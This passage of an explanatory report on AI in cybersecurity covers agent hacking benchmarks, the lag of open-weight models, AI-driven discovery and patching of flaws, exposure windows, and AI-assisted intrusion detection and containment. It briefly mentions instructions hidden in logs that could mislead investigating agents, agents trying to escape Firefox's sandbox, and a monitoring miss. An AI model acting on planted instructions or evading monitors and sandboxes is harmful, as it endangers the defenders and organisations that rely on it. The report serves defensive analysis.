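ARTEMIS's second place is a fragile result. The third-place participant scored 90.0, and the severity bonus for one serious flaw is 5 points, so a single extra discovery could have reversed their order. Each version of ARTEMIS also ran only once. It's safer to conclude that the agent performed at the level of the stronger professionals, which was already remarkable for models from the first half of 2025.

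GPT-5 beat half of the professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, but inside an older agent called CyAgent it came last among all those that found anything. The older agents tended to stop early, sometimes within 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS kept notes, divided up the work and carried on. Because only the software around the model changed, this is much better evidence for the importance of orchestration than Anthropic's study of banned accounts. ARTEMIS made no difference on Cybench, a set of short puzzles, so testing only on short puzzles would have missed the effect.

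One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional.

People with no expertise have gained too. RAND, an American research organisation, gave novices and technical users eight hours to solve hacking puzzles with chatbots running on the best models of August 2025. Both groups found the harder puzzles very difficult. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, users without cyber expertise can now solve all of them with an agent. This partly answers section 3's open question about beginners, though solving a puzzle is much easier than robbing a company.

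### How far behind are the open models?

Criminals can't count on access to the strongest models, so for many victims the more relevant question is how far open-weight models lag behind.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and about as well on the cyber ranges as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months falls within AISI's newer estimate.

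The growth formula converts a lag in months into a difference in ability. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best model's horizon is 2^(4/4.7) = 1.8 times as long as that of a model 4 months behind, and 2.8 times as long as that of a model 7 months behind. If the best model can handle a task that takes an expert 10 hours, an open model 4 to 7 months behind can handle one that takes about 3.5 to 5.5 hours.

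Open models can trail the leader by fewer months without getting any closer in capability. If horizons double every 8 months, the leader's horizon is 1.7 times as long as that of a model six months behind. If they double every 4.7 months, a lag of three and a half months produces the same ratio. So if progress has sped up since spring, the open models may have to improve faster just to stay as close as they were.

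The lag also depends on the test. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed "The Last Ones" about three months after Mythos Preview first did. Moonshot had planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI tested it jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI, which reported that the model reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5 (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 was clearly more than three months behind on writing exploits. On ExploitBench it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so on about half of the flaws.

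Open models are cheaper, though. AISI paid roughly $85 for a 100-million-token range run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimated that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, at their makers' listed prices. DeepSeek's model made the least progress on the range of the four, but an attacker could run it 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### Nobody fights back

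AISI's ranges have no security staff or defensive tools, and models aren't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The ranges' builders also made sure there was a route through the network, which not every real network has. The university in Lin and colleagues' study did have ordinary protections, but its IT staff were only watching for accidents and didn't try to remove anyone from the network.

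Hiding from defenders may be the skill that has improved least. On the evasion tasks in Irregular's tests, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51, though Astra scored far higher than Sol on almost everything else. One comparison on a handful of tasks is too little evidence to conclude that progress in evasion has stopped. But it suggests that progress on undefended ranges could overstate progress against a company that is watching for attacks.

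The autumn attacks settled an older doubt about whether skills measured on artificial tasks would carry over to real networks. Agents got into universities, retailers and critical infrastructure, and in the case Amazon uncovered they found a new flaw on the way. Noise was also less of a handicap than criticism of the tests might suggest.

Those attacks are weaker evidence about the newest skills. The attackers relied partly on open models, and the best open models of that summer were roughly as good as the closed ones of the previous winter. Many of the autumn victims may therefore have faced abilities that AISI had measured months earlier, which had since become cheap and easy to find. (Attackers also bought resold access to closed models, so this won't be true of all of them.)

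It is also unclear how often agents fail against organisations that defend themselves well. Records of failed attempts, like those on the Cairn server, rarely become public. None of the doubling times published so far was measured on a network where someone was trying to stop the attack, though AISI is now adding active defences to its ranges.

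## Can defenders find and repair flaws faster than attackers use them?

An agent can't exploit a flaw that somebody has repaired, however well it does on a cyber range. The skills in section 5 also help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and in 2026 defenders began finding thousands this way. They have been much slower to repair flaws than to find them, and installing each repair on the machines that need it still depends mostly on people.

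### From discovery to restart

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome browser team deals with a flaw and how much of that work it now gives to AI.

| Step | The old way | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Experts read the code, and "fuzzing" programs feed the browser odd input until something breaks | Agents read the code too, and found a flaw more than 13 years old |
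| Confirmation | An expert spends 5 to 30 minutes or more on each report | Software discards spam and duplicates, reproduces the flaw and rates its severity |
| Report | Staff work out who should handle it | Software sends it to the right developer |
| Repair | A developer writes a fix | Agents draft several fixes and criticise them, and a developer reviews the result |
| Testing | Developers write tests for every type of device, which can take weeks | Agents write the tests |
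| Release | A fix typically takes weeks to reach most users | Serious fixes skip the queue, and Google is trying out two security updates a week |
| Installation | The user restarts the browser | On Macs, Chrome restarts by itself if no window is open |

Google says that everything from confirmation to release takes one to two days. The fix then sits on the user's disk and takes effect only when the user restarts the browser. AI hardly affects this delay, which limits how much the other improvements can achieve. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a fix used to take 10 days to release and the average user took another 20 to restart. Making the release ten times faster shortens the total only from 30 days to 21.

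The wait is also dangerous, because Chrome's code is public. An attacker can read a fix as soon as a developer adds it, work out what was wrong, and attack people who don't have the update yet. Even so, Chrome is close to the best case, because one company finds the flaws, writes the fixes and sends them to users automatically. With most software, different people do these jobs.

### DARPA's contest

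The best test of AI on the middle steps, without human help, is still the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built software that had to find flaws in open-source programs, prove that the flaws were real and patch them. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest's design and results, calls it the largest so far for such systems. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company whose system came second, says the rules forbade human interaction and rewarded speed and accuracy.

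The organisers planted flaws in real programs totalling 54 million lines of code. This let them work out what share of the planted flaws a tool had missed, which is impossible with an ordinary program because nobody knows how many flaws it contains.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent, and patched 43, or 68 percent. In the semifinals a year earlier, teams had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. Many reports give lower figures for the final. Cybersecurity Dive, for example, has 77 and 61 percent, because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. (DARPA's page also describes the 68 percent in one place as a share of the flaws identified, but 43 is 80 percent of 54.)

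Teams submitted patches after 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 real flaws.

The two rounds give a rough measure of pace, though the challenges differed. The totals combine the work of seven systems, so they probably overstate what any one system could do. No maintainer has to accept a contest patch and no user has to install it, so the 45 minutes cover only the middle rows of the table above.

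### Two browsers

In 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in SQLite, a small database built into many other programs. Google's threat analysts had seen signs that somebody was preparing to exploit a flaw but couldn't identify which one. Google said the discovery was the first time an AI agent had directly prevented a flaw from being exploited. Techzine, which reported the case, added that Big Sleep had found multiple flaws in real software since its introduction in November 2024. In October 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that CodeMender, an agent that writes repairs, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months.

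Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek reported that the total for the year was over 1,800 by late July 2026.

Early in 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's code and sent Mozilla, the browser's maker, 112 reports in two weeks. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that 22 of the bugs Mozilla fixed as a result were security flaws. Mozilla then built its own system for running agents, and in April it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

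Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 flaws "high" severity, 80 "moderate" and 11 "low". A "high" flaw is one that an attacker might trigger through normal browsing. Mozilla doesn't check whether an attack would work, and one such flaw is usually not enough to take over the browser, because attackers must also get through other layers of protection.

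Mozilla's monthly totals are better evidence of pace. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. It attributes roughly four-fifths of the April total to its own AI searches. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla says the work took months of long days.

The share repaired is 100 percent only because Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws before announcing them. We also can't tell from the number of fixes how many flaws remain. If Mozilla keeps searching as hard and finds fewer each month, that will be better evidence that Firefox is running out of them. In May, Mozilla said it had not yet found them all.

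Mozilla's logs also recorded equally encouraging failures by the agents, which often tried to break out of the browser's protected area by a route that human researchers had used before. Every attempt failed because Mozilla had closed off that whole route with one design change. Such a repair is more valuable than fixing flaws one at a time because it protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

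### Five thousand reports for volunteers

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that selected organisations could use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Outsiders can't tell how many of these the partners have repaired, because Anthropic's public records don't include flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes.

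Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, and those results are public. By 2 November, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Anthropic (2026) explains on its disclosure dashboard what happened to them next:

- outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real;
- Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, 3,225 of them without this independent review;
- maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629.

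Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the dashboard as listing 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on 22 May. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share patched doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

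The backlog of unreported findings is even longer. Nobody had reviewed or reported roughly 28,000 of the candidates. Anthropic also hadn't reported some 4,000 confirmed flaws, although somebody else will already have reported some of these. A list of several thousand confirmed flaws, many with no patch, would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because this figure can include only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which leaves out the slower ones still waiting. At that time, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

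VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, judges the whole project harshly. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixed flaws out of 37,966 findings in Anthropic's ledger, and only 15 more since September. KIberblick checked these figures against the dashboard and concluded that the criticism is partly right and partly based on a misreading.

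That seems right, because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has told them about. The share repaired therefore shouldn't be calculated from all 37,966 candidates. The ledger also omits a project's name until the disclosure period ends, which may be why it lists so few flaws as fixed. In September, VulnCheck itself noted that the dashboard showed 421 patches. The count has since risen to 629, which suggests about 26 patches a week this autumn, up from about 21 a week over the summer.

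The criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program used in many devices, had published their verdicts on 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic's new scanning service. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and accepted six, all of low severity. The success rate was therefore 24 percent, compared with 94.2 percent on the dashboard.

Part of the gap comes from definitions. The security firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if the maintainer will never fix it because attackers can't reach it. Curl's maintainers judged whether each finding was a security problem. Experts have also searched curl more thoroughly than most programs, so its 25 verdicts may not be typical. Still, curl's definition is more useful for repair, since maintainers have to do the work.

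### Half a million fixes

Companies that search their own code seem to repair flaws much faster. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that customers of Codex Security, its scanning agent, had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed between March and June, and that the software had automatically marked over 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI didn't give the total number of findings, so we can't calculate the share that was fixed. The automatic count is also hard to interpret, because a finding may disappear when a programmer deletes or rewrites the code for another reason.

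Anthropic reports that business customers using its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 700 a week. Anthropic says this was faster than the open-source work largely because the businesses were fixing their own code. They also didn't have to negotiate with volunteers about when to make each flaw public.

In November, OpenAI turned to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single automated run that confirmed 948 flaws and drafted a patch for each. Each flaw would let someone with a limited account on a machine gain more control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. OpenAI says the kernel's maintainers are moving quickly, but a drafted patch protects a server only after a maintainer accepts it and the server's owner installs it.

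| Effort | Flaws found | Repaired | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | Snapshot, though Mozilla's monthly totals measure pace |
| Chrome 149 and 150 | Google counts only fixes | 1,072 | Pace, by comparison with earlier versions |
| Anthropic's open-source reports | 5,087 reported | 629 (12%) | Pace, from dashboards in May, September and November |
| Codex Security | Total not given | Over 70,000 marked by people, over 500,000 judged automatically | Snapshot |
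| OpenAI on the Linux kernel | 948 | A draft patch for each | Snapshot |

A slow repair matters more because other people often find the same flaw. A researcher at the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language whose flaws led European governments to take websites offline in October. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Wiz found the same problems independently. Maintainers and companies spent two months preparing the repair and temporary protections before anyone disclosed the flaw publicly.

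Anthropic's ledger has similar cases. In September, VulnCheck identified 18 flaws that had already been patched when Anthropic reported them. Between then and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity attributes this to other people finding the flaws while they waited in the queue, though some entries may repeat others on Anthropic's own list. If researchers keep finding the same flaws within months of each other, defenders should assume that criminals with similar models can find them too.

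### A flaw with nothing to patch

Flaws are easiest to fix before anybody uses the software. HAWK was a proposed US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or an update. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys.

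Halving a key's strength cuts the attacker's work by far more than half, because cryptographers measure strength in bits and each extra bit doubles the work. Cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 makes the attacker's job 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) times easier.

The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 to find the attack on HAWK, a signature method. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody had to write or install a patch. If the attack had been discovered ten years after adoption, every product that used HAWK would have needed a replacement signature method.

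HAWK is a single case, so it can't show how fast defenders are getting. Google does the same thing on a smaller scale every day by having agents check new Chrome code before release. In May 2026, these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

### A week before the patch

Attackers were getting faster long before AI agents existed. Google's threat analysts measure the time to exploit, the number of days between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it repairs. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of its Mandiant investigators, reports that it has fallen below zero. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* gives the figure as minus seven days, which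 means that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out.

The average can be negative even if most attacks come after the patch, so it doesn't show that patches always come too late. If attackers use three of ten flaws 70 days before the patch and the other seven 20 days after it, the mean is minus seven days, but anyone who installs every patch within 20 days is safe from seven of the ten. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody attacks.

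Comparing 2018 with the latest report measures pace, but AI played little part in those years. The M-Trends figures come from investigations in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed and ARTEX spread. They provide a baseline for judging how agents affect the time to exploit, but no comparable figure exists yet for autumn 2026.

Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* also reports that the median time before a flaw joins CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5. This measure is less direct because it partly depends on how quickly CISA updates its catalogue. Rapid7 counted 146 newly published serious flaws under attack in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

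### Six weeks to install it

Organisations, meanwhile, have been getting slower at repairing flaws. Verizon's annual study of data breaches examined how more than 13,000 organisations handled the flaws in CISA's catalogue. CyberScoop reported that the median time to patch one fully rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, and the share fully repaired fell from 38 percent to 26 percent. Two years of figures are weak evidence of a trend.

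Although the share of these flaws that security teams patched fell from 38 to 26 percent, they seem to have patched about as many as before while more kept arriving. The software company in section 1 was in the same position. The median organisation had 11 of these flaws to patch the year before, and Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* puts the rise at roughly 50 percent, which would make about 16. Thirty-eight percent of 11 and 26 percent of 16 are both about four. This is only a rough check, because it multiplies a median by an overall share.

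IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that 31 percent of the breaches in Verizon's study began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability, making this the most common way in for the first time. The study covers October 2024 to November 2025, so the figure predates the autumn wave. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI but expected new models to make the problem worse.

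### Working out the window

Count the day of the patch's release as day 0. If the first working exploit appears on day *E* and the owner installs the patch on day *I*, the exposure window from section 1 is

*W* = max(0, *I* − *E*).

| First exploit | Patch installed | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 30 | 20 days |
| Day −7 | Day 30 | 37 days |
| Day −7 | Day 15 | 22 days |
| Day −7 | Day 3 | 10 days |

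The owner behaves the same way in the first two rows, but the earlier exploit nearly doubles the window of exposure. In the third row, the owner works twice as fast but is still exposed for longer than in the first. However fast the owner works, seven days of exposure remain because there is no patch to install yet. During that week, an organisation has to rely on other measures, such as taking the vulnerable system offline or detecting the intruder.

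Combining Verizon's median of 43 days with the mean of minus seven days would give a window of 50 days. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different sets of flaws and the two counts may start on different days.

Faster discovery by defenders affects the other half of the formula. If they find a flaw before attackers do, *E* can't come before that discovery, and with luck the patch comes out first. But attackers can then use the patch to locate the flaw. Suppose an agent finds a flaw that criminals would not have noticed for two years, and criminals turn the patch into an exploit in three days. The bank in section 1, which installs patches after one day, avoids a future zero-day without being exposed. The hospital, which takes 92 days, is exposed for 89 days when it would otherwise have been safe.

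Finding and patching the flaw was still better than leaving it alone, because the hospital would eventually have faced the zero-day with no patch available. But when many patches arrive at once, organisations that install them quickly benefit first, and slower ones may be worse off for a time.

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a directive that sets deadlines based on risk for US federal agencies to repair flaws. Agencies have 3, 14 or 60 days, and can leave the least dangerous flaws until the next scheduled upgrade, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. Inside Privacy reports that CISA cited AI's effect on both the number of flaws and the time available to fix them.

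The permission to wait may be as useful as the deadline. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. Some attacks go unnoticed, and many of these flaws are new, so the true number is probably higher. Still, if a team can patch only four flaws out of 16, its choice of which four matters a great deal. This approach can fail because attackers with cheap agents can also pick a flaw that nobody considered urgent, like the one in MONAI Label in section 3.

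### The cost of haste

Much of the repair work falls to open-source maintainers, who never agreed to a deadline. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94 percent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 percent of the code added in a year. Several maintainers have told Anthropic that they are severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

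False reports make this worse, because an agent can produce one in seconds while a maintainer may need hours to disprove it. The Center for Internet Security blames such backlogs for the closure of curl's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, and of a similar programme run by the company HackerOne.

Anthropic concluded that its human reviewers couldn't keep up, and *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offers projects free scans by the company's strongest models. Garrity objects that this moves the checking to the maintainers, as curl's 19 rejected reports illustrate, although maintainers choose whether to take part. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme instead pays security researchers to check the findings and prepare patches before maintainers receive them. Its opening five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues for review and dozens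 of accepted patches. This approach leaves volunteers with less work but needs more experts, who are already scarce.

Hurried patches can also break the systems they are meant to protect. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency in November 2026 to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. It was one of several outages between 11 and 17 November. Others hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage.

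One confirmed case doesn't show how often this happens, but more patches will mean more accidents unless testing improves. Suppose one urgent patch in 200 takes down an important system. An organisation that installs 40 a year will have such an outage every five years on average, and one that installs 400 will have two a year. After an outage, managers tend to insist on longer testing, which widens the exposure window again. Agents that write good tests could ease this trade-off, as they have begun to do for Chrome, but they are less help to the hospital because it still needs the manufacturer's approval.

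## Can AI detect and stop an intrusion in time?

Fast patching can't keep every intruder out, because attackers often begin using a flaw before a patch exists. When one gets in, defenders have to notice the intruder and cut off their access before they reach anything important. Software can record the intrusion and raise an alert in seconds, but people usually have to work out what the alert means and take responsibility for shutting something down. An attacker with AI agents may finish before they have done so.

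### Where the time goes

A response to an intrusion has five stages. Zorz quotes Florian Roth of Nextron Systems as saying that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a working system offline can still take an hour. These two times, used below, are an experienced researcher's rule of thumb rather than measurements.

| Stage | What happens | How long it can take |
|---|---|---|
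| Signal recorded | A server logs a login or a command | Immediate, if logging is switched on |
| Alert raised | Software recognises a suspicious pattern in the logs | Seconds (Roth) |
| Alert understood | Somebody works out what is going on | About two days at Hugging Face, over a weekend |
| Decision taken | Somebody with authority agrees to disconnect the system | Up to an hour (Roth) |
| Containment carried out | Staff or software isolate a machine or disable an account | Usually quick for one machine, slower for a large system |

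On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began containment five and a half hours after the alert. That would have been too slow for some of the autumn intrusions, in which Canadian officials say attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. A team that takes Roth's hour has a fair chance of stopping such an intrusion if somebody reads the alert promptly, though much of the three hours may pass before the attacker sets off an alarm. The same team would be too slow to stop the fastest intrusions Zorz describes, in which attackers go from a first foothold to stealing data in minutes.

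The invented company in section 3 shows which delays are worth reducing. The first row of the table gives its delays in minutes, plus one minute for disconnecting the server.

| | Alert raised | Alert understood | Decision taken | Containment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 40 | 60 | 1 | 102 minutes |
| AI reads the alerts | 1 | 1 | 60 | 1 | 63 minutes |
| The manager approves the step in advance | 1 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 42 minutes |
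| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 minutes |

The attacker's agents need only half an hour to take the data, so the company loses it unless it makes both changes. Software that reads alerts instantly helps little if a manager then takes an hour to respond. The company could also slow the attacker down with barriers inside the network. If these stretched the theft from 30 minutes to 70, either change would be enough by itself.

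### How the official advice works

CISA's alert of 30 November recommends measures of both kinds. In *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*, Geller (2026) summarises the agency's position as being that companies need the same protections as before, but more urgently.

Some of the measures prevent intrusions. Taking a forgotten server off the internet gives agents one less thing to test. Login methods that resist phishing, such as a physical security key, make a stolen password useless by itself. CISA also wants organisations to remove older login methods, because attackers will otherwise use those instead.

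Least privilege and segmentation slow down an intruder who is already inside. CISA applies least privilege to machines as well as people, so a device that faces the internet should be able to reach only the internal systems it needs. Segmentation divides the network into parts with guarded connections between them. If a hospital put its reception computers and patient records in different segments, an intruder on a reception computer would need a second break-in to reach the records, which would take time and create another chance of an alert.

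Other measures help defenders notice an intruder sooner. CISA advises organisations to copy their logs to a separate, protected system, because an intruder who controls a server could delete the logs stored on it. It also advises them to watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic, which may be stolen data.

An alarm for bursts of commands is useful even if attackers know about it. Huntress saw an intruder using ARTEX run more than 270 commands in an hour. Suppose a company's administrators rarely run more than 30 an hour, and the company sets the alarm at 60. To stay below the limit, an attacker would have to spread the same commands over at least four and a half hours, which gives defenders more time to notice the intrusion in other ways. The alarm won't catch a spy who works slowly, but it takes away speed, the main advantage of using agents.

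CISA also tells organisations to name the people who may carry out containment steps that managers have approved and technicians have tested beforehand. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, identifies this advance authorisation as one of the agency's main requests. It lets managers decide before an attack, with the finance director present, whether staff may disconnect the payment system, for example. Testing can reveal which other systems would stop working if they did.

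This part of the advice speeds up the decision but still leaves a person in charge of each step. OpenAI's 30-minute rule from section 4 is stronger because it makes containment the default when people hesitate, whereas in most organisations the intruder stays connected.

CISA also asks teams to practise collecting evidence quickly, including copies of a machine's memory. Switching a machine off erases the contents of its memory, which is a reason to isolate it instead.

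### Can AI read the alerts?

Security teams already use AI for work before and after an incident. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) describes a Microsoft product that turns a single article about a threat into checks of whether the customer is exposed, new detection rules and an ordered list of repairs. An analyst might need days to do the same work. A mistake does fairly little harm, because a person can review the list before anybody changes a system.

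Dave Chismon of the NCSC recommends starting with low-risk work of this sort, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

Reading live alerts is harder, mainly because few of them come from real intrusions. As an invented example, suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a month, ten of them from real intruders, and an AI agent flags 90 percent of the real ones and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag nine real alerts and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 8 percent of its reports would be right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent.

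An agent like this would greatly help an analyst, who could read 109 reports instead of 10,000 alerts, but it would cause serious disruption if it disconnected a machine after every report. An accuracy of 99 percent is therefore weak evidence that a product can safely act by itself. A buyer would learn more by asking how many false alarms the product raises per real intrusion on a network like theirs, though few such figures are public.

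The British government has tested AI on the related job of finding flaws in code. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the government's cyber coordination centre, describes a month in which nine government organisations used AI to check their published code. They spent £13,000 on the models and produced 407 findings, or about £32 each. One team passed each program through six AI stages, with each stage challenging the previous one's conclusion. In one case, the software lowered its rating of a flaw after finding a backup mechanism.

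A member of that team nevertheless checked every line, confirmed that the system was exposed and dealt with the false positives. The government concluded that agents produce candidate findings far faster than people can confirm them, and that careless use leaves overstretched security staff to do the checking. It also found that how a team divided the task mattered more than which strong model it used. The case study gives no false-positive rate, and the teams were looking for flaws, not intruders. But the problem would probably be worse during an attack, when analysts have minutes rather than weeks to check a finding.

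An intruder can also try to mislead the software. Logs and messages contain text that attackers wrote, so an agent investigating an incident could read hidden instructions like those in section 1's invoice. Mistakes can also happen without an attacker's interference, like the one that would have led Anthropic's monitoring software to miss the Mythos 5 incident.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

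Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, had agents attack and defend at the same time. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a site where people practise hacking legally. Both teams in a match received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent to repair its own machine and another to break into the opponent's, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

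With two teams in every match, there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

| Result | Attempts out of 46 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker got in | 13 | 28.3% | 17–43% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40–68% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept all services available | 11 | 23.9% | 14–38% |
| Defender did both and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% | 8–28% |

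A confidence interval is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the results. These intervals are wide because 46 is a small sample.

Defenders seem to have done better than attackers when a repair counted even if it broke something. Balassone and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.019 for this comparison, which means that if attack and defence were equally likely to succeed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about twice in a hundred experiments. Defenders had no clear lead once their repairs also had to keep services running. The p-value was then 0.81, or 0.21 under the strictest standard, so chance could easily explain either difference.

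The experiment is too small to show that attack and defence are equally hard for AI, although Balassone and colleagues write of "near-parity". For repairs that kept services available, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The 15.2 percent also doesn't mean that attackers broke into the other 85 percent of machines, because they got into only 13 of the 46. In many of those cases, the defender repaired nothing or lost some availability, and the attacker failed too.

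Even the defenders' lead on simple repairs is uncertain. The statistical test treats all 46 attempts as independent, but both teams in a match faced the same machine, and the published results list four machines twice. Defenders did particularly well on the repeats. If you count only the first match on each machine, defenders repaired a flaw in 18 of 38 attempts and attackers gained access in 13, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

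The attacking and defending tasks weren't equivalent either. Defending agents started with the administrator's password to their machine, while attacking agents had only the other machine's network address. That difference in access is realistic, but repairing any one flaw is less demanding than getting past every defence. People also had to redirect agents that went astray, so the test wasn't fully autonomous.

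Two of the seven researchers, Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches, work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, the software that ran the agents. Their paper ends by recommending CAI to defenders and urging them to adopt such tools quickly. This gives them a reason to want defensive AI to look good. But they also published the results that weaken the headline figure and a list of every match, so readers can check the counts.

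The most useful finding is that 14 of the 25 successful repairs came with some loss of service. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote logins. Some outages had other causes, since in one match both teams lost most of their availability points without repairing anything. Even so, a company would not accept a security team that interrupted a service in more than half of its repairs.

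Both sides would do far better with the models of late 2026, but the experiment doesn't show which would gain more. It tested repairs under time pressure and didn't require anyone to detect or remove an intruder. But a defender who isolates a machine faces the same problem of keeping services running, often with higher stakes.

### When the defender causes the outage

Attackers' agents can learn easily from failure because an exploit either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. Chismon argues that defenders have neither advantage. They often have no clear sign that a defensive action has succeeded, and they must act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A new firewall rule can halt a business as completely as an intruder could. According to Martin, Chismon thinks some board members would see little difference between the two.

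We can write the choice in the same form as the attacker's inequality in section 1. Let *q* be the chance that an alert is real, *D* the damage that containment would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Automatic containment pays when

*q* × *D* > *C*.

If the agent whose reports are right 8 percent of the time isolates an employee's laptop, the company might lose $200 of work, while a real intruder on the laptop might go on to do $50,000 of damage. Eight percent of $50,000 is $4,000, so the company should let the agent act even though it will usually be wrong. Disconnecting the main order system might cost $1 million and, if the intrusion is real, prevent $5 million of damage. Eight percent of $5 million is only $400,000, so a person should check first. With an agent that is right half the time, the company could automate that step too.

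The NCSC offers a framework with the same purpose, which judges whether to automate an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A hospital might compare two containment steps like this:

| | Isolate a receptionist's laptop | Disconnect the patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One person | Every ward |
| Impact | An hour of lost work | Staff go back to paper |
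| Criticality | Low | High |
| Predictability | Technicians do it every week | Other systems may fail too |
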